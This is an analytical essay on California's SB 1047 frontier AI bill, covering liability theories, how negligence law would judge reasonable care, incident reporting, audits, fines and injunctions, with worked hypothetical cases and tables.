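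The usual objection is that this would slow innovation. Weil replies that a model worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable after its developer pays for the damage. That holds only if the developer collects enough of the benefit. A model that helps scientists develop a cheap vaccine might save many lives but earn its maker very little, so a company that had to pay for all the harm could hold back a worthwhile model. The objection is weaker for the gravest risks, where the potential loss is so large that a little delay would often be worth it.

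Bankruptcy is a harder problem, as Weil himself points out. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the expected payment is only $100 million, even under strict liability. When a smaller accident reveals the larger danger, Weil would make up the difference with punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. If such an accident happened on average once in ten years, an extra $9 billion each time would cover the missing $900 million a year. The arithmetic works, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and for that it would need much the same evidence that the careful developer lacked.

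He also proposed insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer to cover the model before deploying it. The insurer would in effect be asking for assurance, and it could refuse coverage or charge a very high premium if nobody could measure the risk.

Strict liability would also apply mainly after someone had been hurt, so it could not have replaced the duties before training. Weil wanted both. The enrolled bill did not create strict liability, but it did not rule it out either, because its duties added to those under other law and did not limit existing remedies. An injured person could still have asked a court to treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, although Weil expected courts to be reluctant to do so for software.

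### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. British law requires one for offshore oil platforms. OpenAI had been among the companies that raised concerns about SB 1047 in 2024, and Crouse reports that two of its former employees criticised the company that year for opposing even "extremely light-touch requirements".

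The proposal is closer to reasonable assurance than to reasonable care. A safety case is a claim about the system and the conditions in which it runs, so a developer cannot make one merely by listing its precautions. The burden of making the case also falls on the developer, who may be unable to make it if nobody can measure the remaining risk. The run would then have to stop.

But a safety case for *continuing* a run could be much easier to make than the assurance SB 1047 required in June, which had to cover the finished model and its derivatives before training began. In the example run, the company could test the partly trained model at each checkpoint and argue from the results that the next tenth of the training was acceptably safe. The case might also cover only the dangers of training itself, such as theft of the weights or a model reaching outside systems, and leave the dangers of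 public release for a later one.

The requirement's strictness would depend on what counted as "acceptably safe" and who decided. If developers judged their own safety cases, the requirement would share a weakness of the June text, which let a developer start training without anyone outside the company accepting its assurance.

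## How a court would have judged reasonable care

The enrolled bill required reasonable care in the protocol, the testing and the safeguards, but did not define the term. It relied on negligence law and added a short list of considerations for the court. A court could have had to judge reasonable care if the Attorney General sued a developer for violating the bill, or if people injured by a model sued under ordinary negligence law, which the bill left in force.

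### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a criminal group uses a company's model to attack a power grid, and a patient dies when her hospital loses power. Her family sues the company. They have to show that each of these four things is more likely true than not:

- Duty: the company owed her a duty to take care. According to Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, modern courts usually treat this as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants seldom dispute it.
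- Breach: the company took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its position.
- Causation: she would not have died without that carelessness, and the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable.
- Damage: she suffered a kind of loss that courts compensate.

A negligence claim requires damage. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence. Courts also tend to reject claims for purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a day's sales in the blackout would probably recover nothing unless its property was damaged too. The bill counted "at least $500 million of damage" from such an attack as a critical harm but did not say whether lost sales were included in the total.

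Most of the argument would have been about breach. The standard is the same for everyone in a similar position, so a developer could not excuse itself by saying its staff had never heard of a common safety technique. But Choi adds that a reasonable developer does not have to adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice.

### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

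In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the best-known test for breach as a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice the test compares the burden of a precaution with the reduction in expected harm.

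Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would reduce the expected harm by $450,000 (0.0009 × $500 million), and a reasonable company would take it if it cost less than that. If the harm were $50 billion, the threshold would be $45 million.

The test counts harm to everyone, including harm the company could not pay for. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion disaster, and has three safety programmes to choose from. The last two columns of the table show how a court and the company would each assess the programmes.

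| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Cost to the company, plus expected damages if it is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under the Hand test, the company should choose the comprehensive programme, because the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. If the company had to pay for any disaster regardless of fault, it would do best with the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence improves on this, because more care gives a company a better chance of escaping liability altogether. His figures only partly support this. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the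 company pays $50 million and owes nothing, which is less than the $60 million the basic programme would cost it. If a court would accept only the comprehensive programme, a company concerned only with money would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

### Why nobody could fill in the numbers

For a frontier model, every input to this calculation is a guess. The next table shows the value of a precaution that removes 90% of a risk, for three starting probabilities and two sizes of harm.

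| Chance of harm without the precaution | Value against a $500 million harm | Value against a $50 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $4.5 million | $450 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $450,000 | $45 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $45,000 | $4.5 million |

Two honest experts could disagree about which row and column apply, and their answers could differ by a factor of 10,000. There is no record of past disasters to settle the matter. How much risk a precaution removes is also uncertain, because attackers will look for ways around it. For mass casualties, someone also has to put a price on lives.

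Even the burden of a precaution is hard to measure, because it includes what users lose. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the model refuses to answer, some people are safer, but many others go without useful information. A court applying negligence law can count that loss even though the developer earns little from such answers.

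Jurors in an ordinary California case do not see the formula. The standard instruction tells them to decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. Lawyers would therefore have argued over less precise evidence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists precedent and expert opinion among the things courts consider, and says that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. AI had few such standards. Choi notes that, according to NIST's framework for AI risk, experts do not agree on how to measure such risks reliably.

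### The four considerations in the bill

Section 22606(b) directed the court to evidence about the developer's conduct, which is much easier to obtain than a probability of disaster. Under it, the California Legislature made four things relevant to whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
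- whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models, in both quality and implementation;
- the quality and rigor of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm.

All four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court would have had to accept evidence on each as relevant, but none would have settled the case. A superior protocol would not have guaranteed a developer protection from liability, and a developer with an inferior protocol could still have won if its protections were adequate. The court could also have weighed unlisted matters, such as the cost of a missing precaution or an obvious warning that managers ignored. The bill did not assign weights to the considerations, so two courts could have reached different results on the same facts.

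### Two developers after the same attack

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, sell access to equally powerful models. In each case a criminal group gets precise instructions from the model, attacks a power grid and causes $600 million of damage.

Alder's protocol is excellent. Before the model goes on sale, a screening program has to block 99% of test requests for help with cyberattacks. Staff must also review suspicious accounts within a day. But the program blocked only 91%, managers launched on schedule, and the review team was three weeks behind when the attackers signed up. Birch's protocol requires only that the company train the model to refuse harmful requests and run one public test of hacking ability. Birch did both on time and kept the records. It had no screening program, although most of its rivals did.

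| Consideration | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | Strong | Weak |
| Following it | Poor | Faithful |
| Comparison with rivals | Better on paper, worse in practice | Worse on paper, and so in practice |
| Investigating and managing risk | Good testing, results ignored | Little testing, no further action |

Both companies would probably have lost. Alder's own 99% figure is the most damaging evidence against it, because it shows that the company knew what was needed and launched without it. Alder also broke the separate duty to implement the protocol "as written", which did not depend on reasonable care.

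Alder might answer with the Hand test. If fixing the program would have meant a delay costing $20 million, and would have cut the chance of a $600 million harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the delay would have reduced expected harm by only $540,000. But a court judges a decision by what the company could have foreseen at the time. On launch day, the same weakness also exposed the public to much larger attacks. For a $50 billion harm, the same cut in probability would have reduced expected harm by $45 million.

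Birch's good record would have helped it little. Its staff carefully carried out a plan that left out a protection most competitors used, and their use of it makes it hard to argue that the protection was impractical. The protocol probably violated the bill too, since it had to specify protections that would amount to reasonable care if they worked.

Alder would have been more exposed to punitive damages, which courts award for conscious disregard of a danger, because it had the test result. The considerations on a protocol's quality and how it compared with rivals' protocols weighed against promising less, which a cautious lawyer might advise, because a company that lowered its promises to make them easier to keep would have moved from Alder's position to Birch's.

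### When no better precaution existed

Neither company could say that it had done everything possible. Weil argued that strict liability was needed because a developer that had done everything possible would escape liability for negligence. Ramakrishnan disagrees because he thinks releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 English case in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. One judge said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take.

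Ramakrishnan is right about the principle, and practice so far fits it. He found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In the case of a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards.

The four considerations all concern how a developer did its work. None covers the decision to train or release a model, so the state would have had to rely on the words "not conclusive" to raise that decision in court.

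### Whether rivals set the standard

In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Their crews had missed the weather warnings because neither tug had a working radio. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1932 decision in the case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Learned Hand's court found the tugs at fault even though going without a radio was common practice. A radio was cheap and the cargo was valuable. Since then, courts have treated an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as its definition, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt precautions.

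Comparing a developer with its rivals would have counted against one that did less than the others, but it could also have excused poor protocols if the whole industry's were equally poor. The bill's other considerations limited that excuse, because a court could have judged the quality of each protocol by itself and found them all inadequate. The bill also told developers to consider industry *best* practices, which suggests that the leading company's methods mattered more than average ones.

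Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that careless practices at one frontier company could spread, because competition weakens the others' reasons to be careful. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one company's decision to drop a protection would noticeably change what counted as "comparable". Ramakrishnan suggests a rule that could raise the standard but not lower it. Lawmakers could impose extra penalties on a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that at least one comparable developer used, if the precaution might have prevented it. Under the enrolled bill, such an omission would have counted against the developer as one factor among others.

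The comparison would also have been least useful for the most advanced model, because its developer may have no peers with "comparably powerful models". A court could then have compared that developer with developers of weaker models, but the leading developer could reasonably be expected to do more than they did.

Choi thinks the standard for professionals might suit AI better. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and a doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought is not negligent merely because most colleagues disagree. This standard would give developers room to experiment while methods are still changing. But it is a poor fit for catastrophic risks, because if the accepted custom is unsafe, the standard protects everyone who follows it. The tugboat decision was meant to prevent that result.

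### When somebody else commits the crime

Causation is difficult to prove in the power grid case because the family has to show both that the company's carelessness made a difference and that the criminals' choice to attack does not relieve the company of responsibility.

The requirement to prove causation on the balance of probabilities can defeat a good claim. The precaution in the first example removes 90% of the risk, so if the disaster happens without it, there is a 90% chance that the precaution would have prevented it. A precaution that cuts the risk of a $50 billion harm from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 10,000 is worth $20 million, and a company that refused to spend $1 million on it would plainly be careless. But it would have prevented only 40% of such disasters, so on those numbers alone no victim could prove that it would probably have prevented the one that harmed them.

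Courts sometimes ease the burden of proving causation. In a 1998 ruling cited by Ramakrishnan, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. California's Supreme Court went further in a 1970 case in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Because a lifeguard would also have been a witness, the court made the hotel prove that his absence had not caused the deaths. By the same reasoning, a developer that failed to keep the records the bill required might have had to prove that its carelessness had not caused the harm, which would have given developers a strong reason to log how people used their models.

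When a criminal's choice contributed to the harm, most courts now ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. AI developers would have trouble denying that they could, since their own safety frameworks discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. Courts might treat AI developers the same way.

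Some protection of this kind is sensible. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice uses the skill to steal from a crypto wallet. Hardly anyone would blame the developer for that. The bill drew a similar line by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and by covering only critical harms. Within those limits, the duty to take care against "materially enabling" a harm directly covered other people's crimes, so a developer could hardly have told the Attorney General that it had no duty to prevent them. It could still have argued that its carelessness made no difference, for instance because the attackers would have used a rival's model.

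Choi thinks a developer has a stronger claim that it could not foresee the harm if someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. The bill would have weakened this argument by requiring developers to explain in their protocols how testing dealt with such modifications.

Some people doubt that juries can judge questions like these well. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), written by a critic of expansive liability, describes how a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, although the federal regulator had rated the chemical an unlikely cause of cancer. Appeals reduced the award to $21 million. The case did not involve AI or the bill's standard of care, but the same worry applies. The bill's four considerations would have helped a court decide whether a developer had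 been careless, but not whether that carelessness had caused the harm.

### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for danger

A company that studies the risks of its product creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. According to Ramakrishnan, they can use internal tests to prove that the product could cause the harm and that the company knew it, which can lead to punitive damages. A company that never ran the tests has less of this evidence to hide. This is a familiar problem with toxic chemicals, but he considers it worse for AI because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do, and no regulator forces them to look.

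The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If it publishes the weights, victims may never be able to show which model the attackers used, but if it keeps the model on its own servers, they may be able to show this from its logs. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce the company's legal risk even though it is the more dangerous choice, but a company that did so without good reason would also be more likely to look negligent.

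The bill's consideration on investigation partly addressed this problem by counting a failure to look for risks against a developer. If Birch had considered a $3 million study of whether its model could plan an attack on a power grid, then cancelled it on a lawyer's advice, the state could have used the cancellation as evidence of poor investigation under section 22606(b). If Birch had instead run the study, found a danger and fixed it, its records of doing so would have been its best defence.

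The consideration would not have helped a company that found a danger it could not easily fix. Suppose the study showed that the model could plan such an attack, and that a reliable fix would take a year. If the company launched anyway, it would look reckless, and the study would be the main evidence against it. A company that expected this result would still have had a reason not to commission the study, and a court might never learn that anyone had thought of it. Because the considerations were not conclusive, a company could also gamble that doing well on the others would make up for thin research.

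The bill's specific duties on testing, records and audits would have addressed this problem better than the consideration. A developer could have designed weak tests, but it could not lawfully have skipped testing. Ramakrishnan's proposals include extra damages for a developer that did not employ competent independent investigators, but he concludes that no change to liability rules is likely to be enough without rules that apply before harm occurs. He had earlier been more optimistic about lawsuits, arguing in *The Wall Street Journal* on 24 September 2024, five days before the veto, that direct regulation might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he called for independent parties with legal power to check developers' work.

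The consideration covered only the risks of critical harm that a model posed, so it would have given a developer no reason to find out whether its model had already contributed to smaller injuries, which could be the earliest warning of something worse.

### What the bill added to negligence law

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues used a hypothetical company to illustrate the duty of care that developers already owed. The company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The company may be liable for its poor containment. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in much the same way.

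The bill's largest addition was that the state could act on a violation without waiting for an injury. It gave injured people no new claim of their own, but it would have changed private lawsuits, because courts often treat breaking a law meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The family in the power grid case could have argued that the company used the model without assessing it or never published a protocol. This would have worked best with definite requirements like these. It would have helped less with the duty to take reasonable care, because the family would have had to prove carelessness to show that the company broke that duty, and they would already have been trying to prove carelessness.

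The family could also have read what the company had promised in the published protocol before spending anything on a lawsuit. They would not yet have had the full version or the test records, but the records would have existed, and a court could have ordered the company to hand them over.

The bill would also have voided any contract term that waived a developer's liability under it, or passed that liability to customers in exchange for access to the model. Without that rule, a company could have written into its terms of service that whoever built an app on its model would pay for violations of the bill.

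The bill would have changed very little for injuries below the level of critical harm. Someone harmed this way by a chatbot would still have had to rely on ordinary negligence law and could not have used the four considerations. The same would have been true of anyone injured by a model too small or too cheap to train for the bill to cover.

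## Oversight and enforcement before any harm

Because people injured by a model can sue only after the injury, SB 1047 had to settle who would check on developers before any harm occurred and what the state could do if one broke the rules. Until August 2024, the bill assigned oversight to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and let the Attorney General seek large fines without showing that anyone had been hurt. The August amendments removed the office from the bill, split up its work, and allowed fines only where a violation had caused harm or created imminent danger. They also removed a condition that had limited court orders.

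### The Division as planned in June 2024

The spring text, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, put the Division in the Department of Technology, which usually approves and oversees the state's own computing projects. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) moved it to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models independent of the Department.

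The Division would have received every developer's protocol, yearly certification of compliance and incident reports. Its staff would have reviewed the certifications each year, published a summary of their findings, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. They would also have written guidance on preventing critical harms, updated the computing thresholds from 2027, and accredited auditors for three years at a time. The Division could have charged fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of this work.

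Some of the Division's other tasks had little to do with checking developers. It had to draft jury instructions for the state's courts to consider, describe the kinds of AI events that might justify a state of emergency, and appoint two advisory committees, one on emergencies and one on open-source AI.

The committee's staff stressed that none of this was a state licensing regime. That was true of training, but less clear for use and release. The June amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. A private auditor could have delayed a launch by withholding the certificate, and the state would have decided which auditors were accredited. The 3 July text, reproduced on LegiScan, replaced the certificate with a yearly audit and dropped accreditation.

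### Who took over its work

The August amendments removed the Division. Calvin said stakeholders had worried about too much institutional overhead, and that the Division's "three most important responsibilities" had moved to the Government Operations Agency. The Attorney General took over the filings, and no one took over the Division's other duties.

| Function planned for the Division | Enrolled bill |
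|---|---|
| Update the computing thresholds | Government Operations Agency |
| Issue guidance on preventing critical harms | Government Operations Agency |
| Accredit auditors (June), or issue guidance on audits (July) | Government Operations Agency, through binding rules on audits |
| Receive protocols | Attorney General, in redacted form, with the full text on request |
| Receive yearly certifications | Attorney General, as "statements of compliance" |
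| Receive incident reports | Attorney General |
| Obtain records from operators of computing clusters | Attorney General, who already shared this power |
| Publish findings from certifications, and anonymized incident reports | Dropped |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Dropped |
| Charge fees | Dropped |
| Draft jury instructions | Dropped, though the bill now listed considerations for courts |
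| Advise on emergencies and on open-source AI | Dropped |

The loss of expert review was arguably more important than the three changes Calvin named. The July text required someone with technical knowledge to read the certifications and tell the Attorney General about problems. The enrolled bill gave the Attorney General the documents without the advisers and required nobody to read them. The Government Operations Agency was supposed to develop the expertise, but it had no right to see the full protocols, test records or incident reports. It would have written its guidance from the redacted documents available to everyone else.

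The amended bill kept the Board and expanded it from five members to nine, with seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No rule or guidance from the agency could take effect without the Board's approval. The bill required members to be free of outside influence, but let whoever had appointed them dismiss them at any time. Members also could not have a financial interest in an entity the Board regulated, so the member in the one AI industry seat would have had to come from a company too small for the bill to cover, or sell any shares in the companies it did cover.

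### Yearly audits

The August amendments weakened some parts of the bill but strengthened its audit requirements. They moved the first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026 and replaced the July text's guidance for auditors with binding state rules.

Every year, a developer of a covered model had to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with the duties in section 22603, from security to incident reporting. The auditor had a right to the unredacted documents. In the audit report, the auditor had to assess the steps the developer had taken, identify any violations, recommend improvements, and judge whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, under the same limits on redaction that applied to the protocol, and give the Attorney General the full report on request.

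A developer would not have had to follow the recommendations, and an auditor could not have halted anything. The practical effect would have come from publicity and from the Attorney General's ability to use a written finding that the company had broken the law.

The agency had until 1 January 2027 to write its rules, so auditors would have worked through 2026 guided only by "best practices for auditors", few of which existed for frontier AI. The bill also didn't specify when in the year an audit had to take place. If the company in the example began its 58-day run in March 2026 and hired its auditor in November, the first outside check on its preparations would have come six months after the run ended.

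The developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits. The agency's rules had to "ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the process, which would presumably have included limits on conflicts of interest, but no such rules would have been in place for the first year.

### Statements of compliance and the end of perjury

The July text required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury. The enrolled bill still required that officer to sign a statement of compliance but dropped the perjury clause.

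The contents barely changed. The officer had to assess what critical harms the model might reasonably cause and how large they might be, describe how they had verified compliance, and list the materials they reviewed and any outside parties they relied on. The officer also had to assess the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent a critical harm. This last assessment would have been the most useful to the state, because it made a senior person write down the company's doubts about its own plan.

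Companies understandably disliked certifying their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury normally means saying something one knows to be false, but California's Penal Code also covers unqualified statements that the speaker does not know to be true. An officer who certified without qualification that the company had met its duties might have feared prosecution for overconfidence, since some of those duties depended on what a court would consider reasonable. The risk was small because a careful lawyer would have qualified the statement, but that would have given little comfort to engineers asked to sign such documents.

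The enrolled bill did not replace criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, although Tech Policy Press described the change that way. Under the bill, a developer could be fined for a false statement only if harm or imminent danger followed, as with any other violation. The bill separately prohibited misleading statements about a protocol, but only where they already violated another state law. According to Calvin, statements of compliance would have come under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency, so a deliberate lie could still have been an offence.

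The redrafting, perhaps by accident, left statements of compliance outside the enrolled bill's exemption from the California Public Records Act, which covered protocols and audit reports. A journalist could therefore have asked the Attorney General for a copy of an officer's assessment of how the protocol might fail, although the state might have found another ground for refusing.

### Reporting incidents within 72 hours

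A developer had to report an AI safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had happened. The definition covered theft of the weights, a model acting on its own, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model to cause a critical harm, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

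The second way of starting the clock could move the deadline by several days. Suppose an alarm shows two terabytes leaving the example company's network at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and engineers confirm on Wednesday evening that the data were the model's weights. If the alarm alone was enough for a reasonable belief, the deadline passed on Monday evening, two days before the confirmation; otherwise, the company had until Saturday evening.

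In its July letter, Anthropic asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours. Drawing on its experience of releasing models, it argued that the shorter deadline was more likely to distract the people dealing with an incident than to help. The legislature kept the 72-hour deadline. The bill did not specify the report's contents, so a company could have sent a short report on time and the details later, which weakens Anthropic's objection. If model weights were stolen, 15 days would also have been long enough for the thief to use them.

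The Division would have published anonymized versions of these reports. Without it, the reports would have gone to the Attorney General and nobody would have had to share what they contained, so a competitor with the same network weakness might never have learned of the theft.

### How the state would have found out

No provision of the bill required a company to tell the state that it was about to train a covered model. Publishing a protocol would have made a developer known, but a developer that ignored the bill would not have published one.

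Employees were the most likely source of information about violations before any harm. The enrolled bill protected staff, and contractors who worked on critical risks, if they reported a violation to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It also protected warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model fell below the thresholds or the employer had broken no law. The bill barred employers from using contract terms to keep staff quiet, and required them to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

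The Attorney General could also have obtained information from companies that rent out computing clusters. The bill required them to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and provide those records on request. But the Attorney General would have needed a reason to ask, and no outside company would have kept such records on a developer that trained on its own machines.

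### Fines and court orders in July and in the enrolled bill

The July and enrolled texts offered mostly the same remedies but attached the condition of harm to different ones.

| Subject | July text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | The Attorney General, and the Labor Commissioner over whistleblowers | The Attorney General |
| Fines on developers | For any violation from 2026 | From 2026, only for a violation that causes death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
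| Size of fine | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation; 30% for later violations | The same |
| Court orders | Only for a model that had caused such harm or was an imminent risk | No condition |
| Orders named | Modify, shut down or delete the model | None named |
| Damages, legal costs, other relief | Available | Available |

Under the July version of the bill, a company that trained a model without a protocol could have been fined, but a court probably could not have ordered it to write one. Under the enrolled bill, a court could have ordered the company to write a protocol but could not have fined it for lacking one. Calvin's overview lists this change under "simplification of injunctive relief" and does not mention that it removed the requirement of harm for an injunction.

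Injury to one person or damage to one building would have been enough for a fine, without the mass casualties or $500 million of damage involved in a critical harm. Theft also counted, and the bill did not exclude theft from the developer itself. If spies copied the example model because the company had neglected its security, the state could have sought a fine even if they never used it. That made the security duty the easiest of the pre-training duties to punish before the public suffered any harm.

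The condition was also strict in that the violation itself had to cause the harm. If a customer's business had lost property in an attack that used the model, and the company's only violation had been publishing its protocol three weeks late, there would have been no fine, because the delay did not cause the loss. In the July text, the equivalent condition for court orders had concerned the model, and a plaintiff did not have to connect the harm to a particular breach.

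"Imminent risk or threat to public safety" was the vaguest part of the condition. If "imminent" applied only to "risk", any threat to public safety would have met the condition, and the state could have argued that a frontier model without safeguards always posed one. A court would more likely have applied "imminent" to both nouns, since otherwise the condition would have excluded very little.

### The largest possible fines

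The maximum penalty depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market rental prices. The example run costs about $347 million, so a court could have imposed at most about $34.7 million for a first violation and $104 million for a later one.

| Training run | Cost of computation | Ceiling, first violation | Ceiling, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the bill's cost threshold | $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
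| Example run, at $2.50 per chip-hour | $347 million | $34.7 million | $104 million |
| Example run, if the price during training averaged $2.00 | $278 million | $27.8 million | $83.3 million |

The last row reflects an inconsistency in the bill. The legislature had based the coverage test on cloud compute prices at the start of training, but the penalty clause still used prices "at the time of training", so a fall in prices during the run would have lowered the fine.

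The bill also did not explain how to count violations. A company that neglected its security and skipped its audit might have committed one violation or two, and if the second counted as a "subsequent" one, the maximum penalties would have totaled $139 million. The bill capped the total penalty for related violations by cluster operators and auditors, but not by developers.

A developer could not easily have avoided paying these sums by training its models in a subsidiary with no money. If affiliated companies had structured themselves to limit liability unreasonably, and this would frustrate the recovery of penalties, the court had to disregard that structure and hold them all liable.

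### A developer that trained with no protocol

Suppose the example company ignores the bill. It has decent security and can shut the model down, but it starts its training run without writing a protocol. Twenty days later, an employee tells the Attorney General.

This is about as clear a violation as the bill allowed, and the state could not have fined the company for it. Nobody has been hurt. The missing document is not an imminent danger by itself, and a partly trained model on a secure cluster is unlikely to be one either. Damages compensate for losses, and there are none. The state's options under the bill would have been these:

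- An injunction, meaning a court order to write and follow a protocol, and perhaps to stop training until the company had done so.
- A declaration, meaning a formal ruling that the company had broken the law. This might have mattered later, because a court could have treated the next breach as a "subsequent violation", with triple the ceiling.
- Its legal fees, which the bill let the Attorney General recover without any showing of harm.

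California's unfair competition law might have narrowed the gap slightly. It lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, and SB 1047 did not limit the application of other laws. But unless a court counted a very large number of violations, the penalty would have been negligible for a company spending $6 million a day on computing.

The company would therefore have had little to lose by waiting. It would have saved the cost of the protocol if nobody reported it, and if somebody did, it would have had to adopt the protocol anyway and pay legal fees. The omission would have become expensive only after an accident, as grounds for a fine and strong evidence of carelessness. Defying the court's order, however, would have been contempt of court.

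### Whether the state had to show irreparable injury

Much then depends on how easily the Attorney General could have obtained an injunction. Calvin reassured developers that existing California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary".

That is accurate for lawsuits between private parties. For a 58-day run, the relevant order is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants before trial. The California Supreme Court has described the usual test as two connected questions: whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it, and whether the plaintiff has a reasonable probability of winning.

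Public bodies can get injunctions more easily. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county accused a hazardous waste company of breaking a zoning ordinance. Chief Justice Bird asked what test should apply when a government seeks to stop a violation of an ordinance that specifically provides for injunctions. *When will a court order an injunction against a governmental entity*, a legal research page from Alexi, gives part of her answer. Lawmakers who prohibit an activity have already decided that it is harmful, so a court that expects the government to prove a violation may presume harm to the public. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the resulting rule is that once the government shows a reasonable probability of success, the court presumes that the public harm outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave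 or irreparable harm.

SB 1047 specifically provided for injunctions, so the Attorney General would have had a strong claim to the easier test. The company with no protocol could not have produced one when asked, which would have been enough to show a probable violation. It would then have had to prove that the order would do it grave harm, but having to write a protocol would not. Severson & Werson add that the presumption applies even when the order requires the defendant to do something, although courts examine such orders more closely.

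An order to stop training would have been harder to get. Leaving 100,000 chips idle at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost the example company $6 million a day, or $180 million a month. A court might well have found that harm grave. The presumption would then no longer have applied, and the state would have had to show what danger the unfinished model actually posed.

The presumption would also have helped the state less if it claimed that an existing protocol fell short of reasonable care. The Attorney General would first have had to persuade the judge that this claim would probably succeed, with experts on both sides and few accepted standards. Calvin's "high bar" is therefore about right for the bill's vague duties but overstates the burden for its definite ones. For a missing protocol, a skipped audit or an unfiled statement, the state would probably not have had to prove that any injury was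 coming.

### The penalty clause for auditors

The clause on auditors appears to contain a drafting error. It sets a fine "for an auditor for a violation of paragraph (6)" of the audit provisions, but paragraph (6) requires the developer to publish the audit report, so an auditor cannot violate it. Paragraph (7) bans auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. Calvin's overview confirms that the fine was meant for misrepresentation, so the drafters probably added a paragraph without updating the reference.

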